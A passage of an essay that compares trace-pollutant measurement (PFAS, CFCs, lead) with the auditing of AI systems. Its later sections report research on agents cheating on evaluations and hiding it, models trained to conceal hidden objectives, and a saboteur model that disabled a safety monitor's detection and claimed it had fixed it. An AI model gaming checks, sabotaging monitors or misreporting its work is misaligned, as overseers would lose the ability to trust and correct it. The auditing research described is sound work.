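Between the two surveys, average PFOS fell by 32% and PFOA by 25%, while PFNA doubled. The fall in PFOS was consistent with 3M ending production. In a smaller study of blood donors in Minneapolis and St. Paul, 3M scientists found that average PFOS fell from 33.1 ppb in 2000 to 15.1 ppb in 2005.

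A rough calculation shows how large a fall to expect. From three retired workers, 3M had estimated that the body takes 1,100 to 1,500 days to lose half its PFOS. If the donors had taken in no more PFOS after 2000, the level after five years (1,826 days) would have been

33.1 × (1/2)^(1,826/1,500) = 14.2 ppb

with the slower estimate, and 10.5 ppb with the faster one. The measured 15.1 ppb is slightly above both, as one would expect if people were still taking in a little from old carpets, food and water. But three retirees are too few to fix the half-life, and a longer one would fit the data with no new exposure at all.

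### Compounds that nobody had listed

These surveys were all targeted analyses, meaning the chemists chose the compounds in advance and set the mass filters for them. The instrument doesn't record any other compounds in such an analysis. Meanwhile, manufacturers were replacing PFOS and PFOA with other fluorinated compounds, whose structures outsiders often didn't know.

Non-targeted analysis records every ion the instrument can detect and leaves identification until later. It needs a mass spectrometer that can measure mass to several decimal places. A fluorine atom has a mass of 18.998, slightly less than 19, while a hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.008, slightly more than 1. Molecules with many hydrogens therefore tend to have masses above a whole number, while those with many fluorines tend to have masses just below a whole number. For example, the PFOS ion has a mass of 498.930, while the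 bile acid that interferes with it has a mass of 498.289.

Mark Strynar and colleagues at the EPA used this approach on North Carolina's Cape Fear River in a study published in 2015. A fluorochemical plant near Fayetteville, owned by DuPont and later by its offshoot Chemours, discharged waste into the river. The chemists sampled the water at successive points and kept the signals that appeared only where the waste had entered. Among these they looked for families of compounds whose masses differed by 49.9968, the mass of one carbon and two fluorines, or by 65.9917, the same group with an oxygen. Members of an ordinary hydrocarbon family differ by 14.0157. The chemists then worked out structures from the fragments and confirmed them with pure standards where these existed.

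The researchers found 12 compounds that nobody had reported in the environment before. Most had oxygen atoms within the fluorinated chain, so a test for PFOS and PFOA would have missed them. In 2016 a group led by Detlef Knappe of North Carolina State University reported that one of the plant's compounds, GenX, averaged 631 parts per trillion in the river water entering a drinking water plant downstream. Three related compounds gave peaks up to 15 times as large as GenX's. The group had no calibration standards for these, so it could not determine how much of them people were drinking. Most residents of Wilmington, the largest city downstream, learned about GenX from their local newspaper in June 2017.

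The method could find only compounds that survived the sample preparation and formed ions in the electrospray. It also relied on comparing upstream and downstream water, which worked because the pollution had one main source. Blood has no equivalent of an upstream sample, and it contains thousands of natural compounds that differ from one person to the next.

### Fluorine that the lists leave out

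Another way to check a list of identified compounds is to measure how much fluorine it does not account for. Chemists extract the organic compounds from a sample, wash out the free fluoride, burn the extract and measure the fluoride released, which gives the extractable organic fluorine. They then subtract the fluorine in the compounds they have identified from this total. Taves made a similar subtraction in 1968.

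Leaving out one compound can change the sum a lot. In a study for the Nordic Council of Ministers, researchers tested 215 serum samples from 143 people for 64 PFAS. They detected 20, seven of them in every sample. The most abundant was trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a two-carbon compound that most earlier surveys did not include. The last column below shows each median multiplied by the fraction of the compound's weight that is fluorine.

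| Compound | Carbon atoms | Median in serum (ppb) | Fluorine (ppb) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFA | 2 | 6.75 | 3.4 |
| PFOS | 8 | 2.54 | 1.6 |
| PFHxS | 6 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| PFOA | 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The other three | 7 to 10 | 0.46 | 0.3 |

The six longer compounds add up to about 3.0 ppb of fluorine, and TFA adds another 3.4 ppb. A laboratory that tested for everything in the table except TFA would miss more than half the fluorine. The sum is approximate because adding the medians of separate compounds doesn't necessarily give the median of their total.

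TFA is easy to miss. Its fluorinated tail is so short that the usual column barely retains it, so it comes out almost immediately, along with salts that interfere with the electrospray. Laboratories also use TFA in their own solvents, so blank samples can contain high levels of it. Some of the TFA in the environment forms in the air when refrigerants that replaced CFCs break down.

Whether unexplained fluorine is a concern depends on which compounds contain it. In 2025 Bridget Ruyle and colleagues reported that in wastewater from eight large American treatment plants, the six PFAS that the United States had decided to regulate in drinking water made up only 7 to 8% of the extractable organic fluorine. Most of the rest, 62% in the treated water, came from medicines that contain fluorine. Chemists can't distinguish a prescription drug from an industrial pollutant by burning a sample, so they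 need mass spectrometry again to identify the compounds.

Also in 2025, researchers in North Carolina retested blood that Wilmington residents had given between 2010 and 2016, before the public knew about GenX, and this time included very short compounds. They found higher levels of both TFA and PFMOAA, a three-carbon compound, than of PFOS. Strynar's team had found PFMOAA in the river years earlier, but toxicologists had generally expected molecules that small to leave the body too quickly to build up.

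## Whether the instrument or the concern came first

Detecting a substance, recognising it as a hazard and acting on it can happen decades apart. The three histories seem to support the claim that new measuring ability, rather than new concern, led people to discover these hazards, but that claim combines the three events. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws on case studies of older hazards, treats the first credible warning and the first action as separate questions. The table below adds the first detection and the history of the instrument.

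| | CFCs | Lead from petrol | PFAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument available | Electron capture detector, 1959 | Mass spectrometry in a clean laboratory, 1953 | Ashing and a fluoride electrode, 1966; tandem mass spectrometry, 1990s |
| Original purpose | Analysing fats for medical research | Finding the age of the Earth | Measuring fluoride in serum |
| First detection | About 1970, in Irish air | 1963, as an excess in surface seawater | 1968, in Taves's own serum |
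| First claim of hazard | 1974 | 1922 | About 1961 inside DuPont; 2000 in public |
| First rule | 1975, Oregon law against CFC spray cans; 1978, national US ban | 1924, New York ban on sales | 2002, US notification rule for PFOS compounds |

The 1963 entry marks the first good evidence that industry had contaminated the oceans with lead, though laboratories had measured lead in blood long before Patterson. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), Needleman and Gee report that New York banned leaded petrol after five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. They also describe an American law of 1723 that banned lead coils in rum stills, so governments were regulating lead long before anyone could measure traces of it. For PFAS, according to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), DuPont's toxicologists linked low doses to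 enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence. The 2002 rule required companies to notify the EPA before they resumed making or importing certain PFOS compounds, but it did not ban them.

Only CFCs follow the order the claim predicts, from instrument to detection to alarm to regulation. With lead, the alarm and the first ban came about 40 years before the detection. With PFAS, a company had private evidence of harm before anyone found the compounds in the general population, and the public learned of that evidence decades later.

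The researchers' original purposes are still good evidence for the claim. Lovelock wanted to know where haze came from, Patterson wanted to date the Earth, and Taves was studying the effects of fluoridated water. None of them was looking for the pollutant he found. Ettre and Morris recall that even the companies that sold the electron capture detector were unsure at first what it was for. They had to show customers possible uses, and one company's advertisement showed five pesticides in an earthworm extract.

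These scientists did have concerns, but about different problems from the ones they uncovered. Lovelock suspected that the haze was industrial pollution, and Taves was worried about people with kidney disease.

Pesticides don't fit the claim well either, because Rachel Carson's evidence came from methods older than the detector. Scientists also suspected leaded petrol was dangerous without needing a mass spectrometer. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

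### What would have happened without the instrument

Without the electron capture detector, nobody would have found CFC-11 in Irish air around 1970. In an interview for Web of Stories, Lovelock says that his later measurements at sea "started the ozone war". But other scientists were approaching the problem in other ways. Stolarski and Cicerone were thinking about volcanoes and rocket exhaust when they worked out how chlorine destroys ozone. Manufacturers also knew roughly how much CFC they had sold, so even without measurements, a chemist could have asked where it had gone.

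The ozone hole would have appeared even without the detector, and the British instrument that revealed it was a 1920s design. Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica also had useful readings from 1982, although RealClimate notes that few people appreciated them when they were published in December 1984. So losing the detector might have delayed the warning by about eleven years, from 1974 to 1985. By then the northern hemisphere had roughly three times as much CFC-11 as in 1971. Scientists would also have had to explain the hole without a decade of earlier work on CFCs and chlorine.

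Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, asked what scientists would have seen with today's satellites in 1950. They used 16 runs of a climate model with the same historical emissions but slightly different starting conditions. They took the average of the runs as the trend caused by outside influences such as emissions, and the spread between runs as the natural variation. They counted ozone loss as detectable from the first year in which the trend exceeded 1.96 times the natural variation and stayed above that level.

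That year was 1957 in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, the solvent that had disabled Lovelock's early detector for weeks. In 1950 it accounted for about 69% of the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine that people had added to the stratosphere.

The ground instruments of the 1950s would have missed this loss even with careful use, because they measured all the ozone overhead, and natural variation in that total was at least twice as large as the loss. The loss stood out only at heights where ozone hardly varies from year to year. The date of 1957 depends on the model simulating natural variation accurately, which the researchers could check against satellite data only for 2005 to 2014. It also depends on scientists being able to remove the effect of the 11-year solar cycle. Without that correction, the date moves to 1963. Guan and colleagues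 add that nobody can know whether an earlier discovery would have changed what people did.

The history of lead gives some reason to doubt that the instrument came first, because critics were concerned about lead for 40 years before they had the instrument. After the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, a government committee had seven months to study 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and said the research must continue. According to Nriagu, newspapers reported this as a finding that leaded petrol was safe.

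Patterson's measurements undermined Kehoe's argument that existing lead levels were natural. Herbert Stokinger, a former chief of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, complained that Patterson's 1965 article "has furnished the requisite fire" for groups that wanted to investigate. This suggests that the instrument mattered a great deal, because people had been raising the same worry without success since the 1920s.

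Yet American petrol would probably have lost most of its lead without Patterson. Carmakers were adopting catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins the platinum in them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the EPA feared that engineers would develop converters without platinum, removing this reason for unleaded petrol. The agency therefore also ordered lead reductions on health grounds, and industry challenged the order in court and lost. Evidence like Patterson's supported the health argument but had nothing to do with the converters. Needleman notes that removing lead from petrol took 60 years, compared with two years to introduce it.

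For PFAS, the early instruments made little difference to the public. Without ashing and the fluoride electrode, Taves would not have found organic fluorine in serum and Guy would have had no reason to telephone 3M. Outsiders would then probably have had to wait for tandem mass spectrometry in the 1990s, which is roughly how long the public waited anyway. But Travis concludes that Taves and Guy's evidence, together with 3M's own identification of PFOS, led the company to start intensive research on measuring these compounds.

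### What would have happened without the concern

Rowland's work on CFC-11 began out of curiosity, and he might easily have missed Lovelock's results. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he heard about them at a workshop organised by a US Atomic Energy Commission official with whom he had earlier shared a train compartment to Vienna.

*The Discovery of Global Warming* says that Lovelock did not want to stir up environmentalists, so in 1973 he described CFCs as posing no conceivable hazard.

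But Molina and Rowland relied on research prompted by an existing worry, that nitrogen oxides from planned supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. They calculated that if manufacturers kept releasing CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1972 rate, the gases would eventually produce about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth. Other researchers had estimated that the same number of nitric oxide molecules from aircraft would reduce ozone by 6%. Without the argument over aircraft, it would have been harder to see that a few dozen parts per trillion of an unreactive gas could matter.

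Concern also led to rules before anyone had measured the harm. The United States banned CFC propellants seven years before the British team reported the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had predicted a loss in the upper stratosphere, which observers did not report until the late 1980s. The ban covered only one use, however, and *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* reports that the issue then faded from public consciousness while people went on using CFCs in refrigerators. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that continuing to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1977 level would eventually reduce ozone by 5 to 7%.

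According to the New Statesman (2012), Rowland kept calling for wider bans on CFCs, and his colleagues shunned him for it. For nearly a decade, hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak. Governments agreed to limit CFC production in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

With PFAS, 3M could measure organic fluorine in ordinary people's blood for more than 20 years before it notified the EPA. The public was not alarmed during that time because hardly anyone outside the industry knew the results or understood what they meant.

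Concern within the companies did produce better methods. By 1981, after worries about PFAS releases from finishing processes, DuPont had developed ways to measure traces of PFOA in blood and water. Public concern later had a similar effect. In 2009 the EPA published its first validated method for PFAS in drinking water, which covered 14 compounds and could detect PFOS at 1.4 parts per trillion.

The claim therefore holds for the first detection in all three cases, but not for what came afterwards. The first warnings about lead did not depend on measurement, and measuring PFAS was not enough to produce a public warning. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* (2013) warns that evidence can be insufficient, misinterpreted or ignored. The 1926 committee had too little evidence on lead, and newspapers then misread its report. The evidence on PFAS was good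 enough, but a company withheld it.

### Who decides what to measure

The historian Derek de Solla Price argued in *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984) that new instruments and craft techniques open up new areas of science more often than theories do. The physicist Freeman Dyson similarly counted, in *Imagined Worlds* (1997), about twenty scientific revolutions in 500 years that began with new tools and only six or seven that began with new concepts. In his view, a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool reveals new things that scientists have to explain. CFC-11 in clean Irish air is a good example of something a new tool revealed.

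Price and Dyson wrote about how science advances, so they counted a discovery as a success whoever made it. With a pollutant, it matters a great deal who has the result. A better instrument in 1980 might have helped the public if it had been in Guy's laboratory, but it would not have helped them much at 3M.

In *Sick Building Syndrome and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2006), the historian Michelle Murphy describes how many American office workers, most of them women, reported falling ill at work in the 1970s and 1980s. Inspectors tested the air with instruments and exposure limits designed for factories, and usually found nothing wrong. Murphy calls such an arrangement of instruments, standards and institutions a "regime of perceptibility" because it makes some harms visible and leaves others undetected.

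3M's work on fluorine fits this description. In 1983 its chemists published an automated method for screening factory workers' blood. Travis quotes them as saying they had not used it on the general public, whose levels would be lower. Kehoe's research had a related weakness, because his comparison group had also been exposed to lead.

Sociologists including Scott Frickel and David Hess use the term "undone science" for research that citizens' groups consider important but nobody funds or completes. The term is easy to apply in hindsight, because someone can always name a study that would have helped. Leaded petrol is a stronger case because the government's own committee asked for such a study in 1926. Kehoe advised that industry rather than the public should pay for further work, and the Public Health Service agreed.

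Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads the AI research organisation Transluce, is more optimistic about what instruments can do. He argues that measurement makes problems visible, lets people hold someone responsible, and makes rules enforceable. One of his examples is methane, a greenhouse gas that leaked from oil and gas sites in huge amounts before infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Satellites can trace a leak to its operator, and Steinhardt says that companies now repair major leaks within days of detection. He also credits the technology with leading the European Union to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. He draws on such cases to propose tools for auditing AI.

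The methane case is good evidence that measurement helps people to act, but it doesn't show that instruments come before concern. Scientists already knew that methane warms the climate. The satellites showed where each leak was, much as measurements downwind of eastern China showed where the unreported CFC-11 was coming from. Lovelock's reading in Ireland could not have led to a repair, because it didn't identify a particular source and nobody yet thought the gas was harmful.

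Steinhardt argues that technology can drive change by making good behaviour cheaper, as well as through measurement. He thinks cheap wind and solar power have probably done the most to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Cost also mattered for lead. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the lead additive, praised alcohol as a clean fuel that didn't make engines knock, but said that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925 his company had invested in lead, and he was denying that any alternative existed.

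### When detection outruns meaning

Sensitive instruments can also detect substances at levels whose effects nobody understands. This caused a problem in American food law under the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred regulators from approving, at any dose, a food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals. A rule with no minimum dose depends heavily on the detection limit, because the same food can pass one test and fail a more sensitive one.

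In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give cancer-causing drugs to livestock if an approved test found no residue in the meat. A more sensitive test could therefore make a legal drug unacceptable. This happened to the growth hormone DES in the early 1970s, when researchers using a radioactive tracer found it in beef liver and the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban it.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes the wider dispute. As detection improved from parts per million to parts per billion, regulators had to judge hundreds of chemicals without agreed methods. When the Food and Drug Administration used the Delaney Clause against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the test rats had eaten unrealistic amounts. Public health advocates replied that the new methods were revealing harms that had always been there. Federal agencies estimated very different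 risks from the same studies.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives cancer to an extra 10% of rats, and that people take in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 100,000 times smaller. If risk is proportional to dose, the extra risk to people is

10% / 100,000 = 1 in a million

The risk is 1 in 100 billion if it is proportional to the square of the dose, and zero if doses below 1 milligram are harmless. Measuring people's intake more precisely would not show which assumption is right.

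In 1983 the US National Research Council responded to these disputes with a report known as the Red Book. It divided risk assessment into four stages: identifying the hazard, relating dose to effect, estimating exposure and describing the overall risk. It also separated this scientific work from risk management, the decision about what to do. The separation was meant to stop officials from adjusting the science to suit a policy or presenting a political choice as a scientific result.

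The essay compares AI to PFAS because companies are spreading both through society before anyone understands the slow, cumulative harms. It supports better measurement of AI but argues that this will not settle policy disputes, because whoever chooses the default assumptions largely controls the conclusions. Its main example is radiation, where US regulators have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt threshold-based limits within 18 months. According to the essay, the order was not a response to new health data. The essay argues that AI poses a similar danger, because a developer's choice of test may determine in advance whether a model looks fit for release.

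The case of lead strongly supports the argument. In the 1960s city air contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. Kehoe had concluded from experiments that 100 micrograms was safe, so the air was at a hundredth of his limit. Patterson estimated the natural level at 0.0005 micrograms, so the same air contained 2,000 times the natural amount. When senators asked what his figures meant, Patterson answered that someone selling lead additives and someone protecting public health would draw different conclusions from them.

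But measurement did settle part of that dispute. Kehoe could no longer reasonably claim that most of the lead in people was natural, and the argument moved on to whether the lead was harmful. After the 1970s, nobody could claim that CFCs quickly disappeared from the air. Better data can rule out one side's factual claims even if both sides still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The problem under the Delaney Clause also came partly from how Congress wrote the law. If a rule specifies an acceptable level, a more sensitive instrument does not automatically change what is legal. In 2009 the EPA advised limits in drinking water of 200 ppt for PFOS and 400 ppt for PFOA, more than a hundred times what its method could detect. Its 2024 rule was closer to the Delaney approach. The agency set a health goal of zero for both compounds and an enforceable limit of 4 ppt, the lowest level it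 thought laboratories could measure reliably.

Another objection is that demands for better measurement can become an excuse for delay. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made this criticism of risk assessment, and the lead industry's record supports him. In 1975 J. F. Cole, who defended the industry, conceded that nobody could know about effects that existing techniques could not measure, but he saw this as a reason for more research, not for strict limits.

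Whether the instrument or the concern comes first depends on who has to supply the proof. At the 1925 conference, a New York doctor named Touart, who had treated some of the poisoned workers, proposed keeping leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. Kehoe wanted to keep selling it until someone showed an actual danger. Both men had the same poor data, and neither could have met the other's standard with the instruments of the time.

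## What a reliable instrument for inspecting AI systems would need

Companies and governments already rely on tests of AI systems, although these tests are much newer than the instruments chemists use to detect trace pollutants. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems because they were repeatedly unprepared for new uses of AI. The requirements of trace analysis can help determine how far to trust such measurements.

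A language model is a program that takes in and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. An agent is a model that can also take actions, such as running commands on a computer. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output.

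### Kinds of instrument

Behavioural evaluations give a model prompts or tasks and score the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, asks agents to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The evaluator needs to see only the inputs and outputs (black-box access).

An agent can produce a million-character transcript on one task, so evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge, to read it. Asking the agent whether it cheated is easier but unreliable. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, agents that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention the cheating either.

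Interpretability tools need white-box access to the weights and internal activity. The table shows what the main instruments take in and put out.

| Instrument | Takes in | Puts out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural evaluation | Prompts or tasks, usually repeated | The share of runs with a given result |
| Transcript judge | A record of what the agent wrote and did | A label for the run or for single actions |
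| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity while the model processes text | A list of active "features", each linked to a topic or pattern |
| Activation oracle | The same internal activity | A description in ordinary language |
| Steering | A prompt, plus a pattern added to the internal activity | A changed answer to compare with the normal one |

### How rare a behaviour a test can detect

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and an evaluator runs it n times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

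(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

| Runs | Highest likely rate if none misbehave | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs is easy to miss in testing, but a model that handles a million requests a day would show it about 100 times a day. Testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the evaluator recognises it every time. If the evaluator catches only 90% of cases, they need about 33,000.

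Evaluators rarely do that many runs. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carries out before releasing a model. The audit produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. If the transcripts were a random sample of ordinary use, finding no misbehavior in them would rule out only rates of misbehavior above about 1 in 700.

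The situations in the audit were not a random sample, because an automated agent wrote them to provoke bad behaviour. This makes rare behaviour easier to find, much as Hansen's team concentrated a serum extract thirtyfold to get a stronger signal. Hansen could divide by the known concentration factor, but nobody knows how much more often a provocative prompt produces sabotage than an ordinary one does, so evaluators can't convert the audit's rate into a rate in everyday use. Treutlein and colleagues therefore treat their scores as useful only for comparing models.

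### False alarms and blanks

A judge makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose that it catches 90% of misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that misbehaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs. Among 100,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct. Anyone who counted every alarm as correct would estimate the rate of misbehaviour at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

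The evaluator can correct the rate by running the judge on transcripts known to be clean, which serve as blanks:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the judge actually flags only 0.9% of clean runs and the evaluator still subtracts 1%, the judge would raise 989 alarms and the corrected rate would be −0.012%, which is impossible. Chemists similarly get a negative concentration when they subtract a blank that is larger than the signal. An evaluator would need about 38,000 clean transcripts to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence.

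Transcripts without suspicious flaws may be as hard to find as human serum without PFOS. Treutlein and colleagues asked a judge to look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, and it found some even in the work of models not trained to sabotage. When they asked only for clear signs, such as destructive actions that could not be mistakes, it flagged none of the benign models' work. But a judge looking only for clear signs would also overlook careful sabotage.

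AISI revised its judge several times to reduce false positives, then checked for misses using examples of cheating that people had found. It presents its results as lower bounds because the judge may still overlook some cases. The check also can't show whether the judge misses tricks that human readers missed too.

Finding the exact moment of cheating is harder still. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test by Meta's researchers that uses 169 transcripts of agents doing AI research. In 41 of them the agent cheated on its own, and the researchers inserted cheating into the other 128. The judge has to give the number of the command where the cheating occurs, typically just one in a transcript that averages 264 commands.

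The best model, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged commands that really are cheats) with recall (the share of cheats that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge with 65% precision and 65% recall would score 65, and so would one with 50% precision and 92% recall. They would suit different jobs, because the second would miss few cheats but half its alarms would be false. The test also has no transcripts without cheating, so the scores don't show how often a judge would accuse an agent that had done nothing wrong.

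*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the judge by putting a deliberate loophole into each task and detecting its use automatically. This should greatly reduce disputes over whether a run counts as cheating, but an agent that cheats in some other way would still go undetected. Targeted analysis in chemistry has the same limit, since it detects only the compounds it is set up to measure.

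### Reference models as calibration standards

Researchers can test an inspection method on a reference model, which they have trained to have a hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

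A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%, partly because single agents tended to stick with their first idea. The researchers had used the game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on models they were not developed on.

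Anthropic built two other kinds of agent. One wrote evaluations for behaviours that researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its evaluation distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for problems without being told what to look for. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

These studies used few reference models, which makes it hard to say how well a method works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They then used two methods, one stronger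 than the other, to train the models not to confess:

14 × 2 × 2 = 56

An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Chemists can prepare their standards the same way as their samples, but AI researchers don't know which kind of training best imitates a behaviour that arises by accident in a commercial model. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training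 leaves recognisable traces inside the model.

All 56 models also had something to find, so an investigator that suspected every model of ten things would do quite well. The success rates therefore measure sensitivity but provide little information about false alarms.

Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones, which served as blanks. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, had two hours to work out which were which. He got all five right, which would happen once in 32 attempts if he had tossed a coin for each model. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

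The automated part of the audit would have caught only one saboteur. The other two had average scores no worse than the benign models', and the summary reports did not flag them as saboteurs, even though some of their transcripts contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. The evidence disappeared in the averaging. As an invented example, suppose that 5 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2. The five raise the average by only

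5 × (10 − 2) / 2,100 = 0.02

Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

This was an easy version of the test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. But even the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial models, which made the saboteurs harder than usual to pick out. The researchers point out that average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5.

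### What interpretability can detect

Reading a model's internal activity might seem to offer what the mass spectrometer gave chemists, a way to identify something without relying on how it appears from outside. The *AuditBench* results don't yet support that hope. The best tools worked from the outside, by changing how the investigator prompted the model. These are some of the success rates across all the models:

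| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user-turn sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual conversation format. In user-turn sampling, it writes what the user would say next. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model finish it. The helper model produces many varied prompts for these techniques. Without the helper model, the techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them or used them badly.

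User-turn sampling, in which a model writes the user's lines, exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and, with no help from any of the interpretability tools, found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted it.

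Tools that look inside the model did help with one that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 run of 16. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. But prefilling and text completion with the helper model each reached 15, so looking inside the model was useful but not necessary.

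Overall, the interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty did particular harm because it often produced false confessions that wasted the investigator's time, much as a chemical method can contaminate the samples it tests.

An investigator can also miss a problem even when the tool produces the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that stored the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

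The evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's 2025 study, interpretability and a search of the training data were key to solving the hidden-objective game. The later study started from a different model and used a small investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. For now, though, an interpretability tool's failure to find hidden behaviour is weak evidence that a model has none.

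### Comparing results between laboratories

Government AI institutes have begun joint tests similar to the comparisons chemists ran for lead. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, so that every participant could test the same model. A further exercise in 2025 covered agents, mainly to study testing methods rather than to rank models.

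Small differences in method can change a result enormously. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report 10%. One that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. To compare results, the institutes also have to agree on the exact version of the model, its tools, and how much time or text it may use.

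Agreement between institutes is also weaker evidence if they use the same judge, because they will share its mistakes, just as laboratories that use similar bottles and acids can share the same lead contamination. Using different judges, or having people read a random sample of the transcripts, would help expose these mistakes.

Facial recognition tests, which use photographs with known right answers, show what a mature comparison can look like. Whittlestone and Clark report that the 2018 academic project Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less well for some skin types and genders. The next year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant differences between groups.

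### What a cheating score measures

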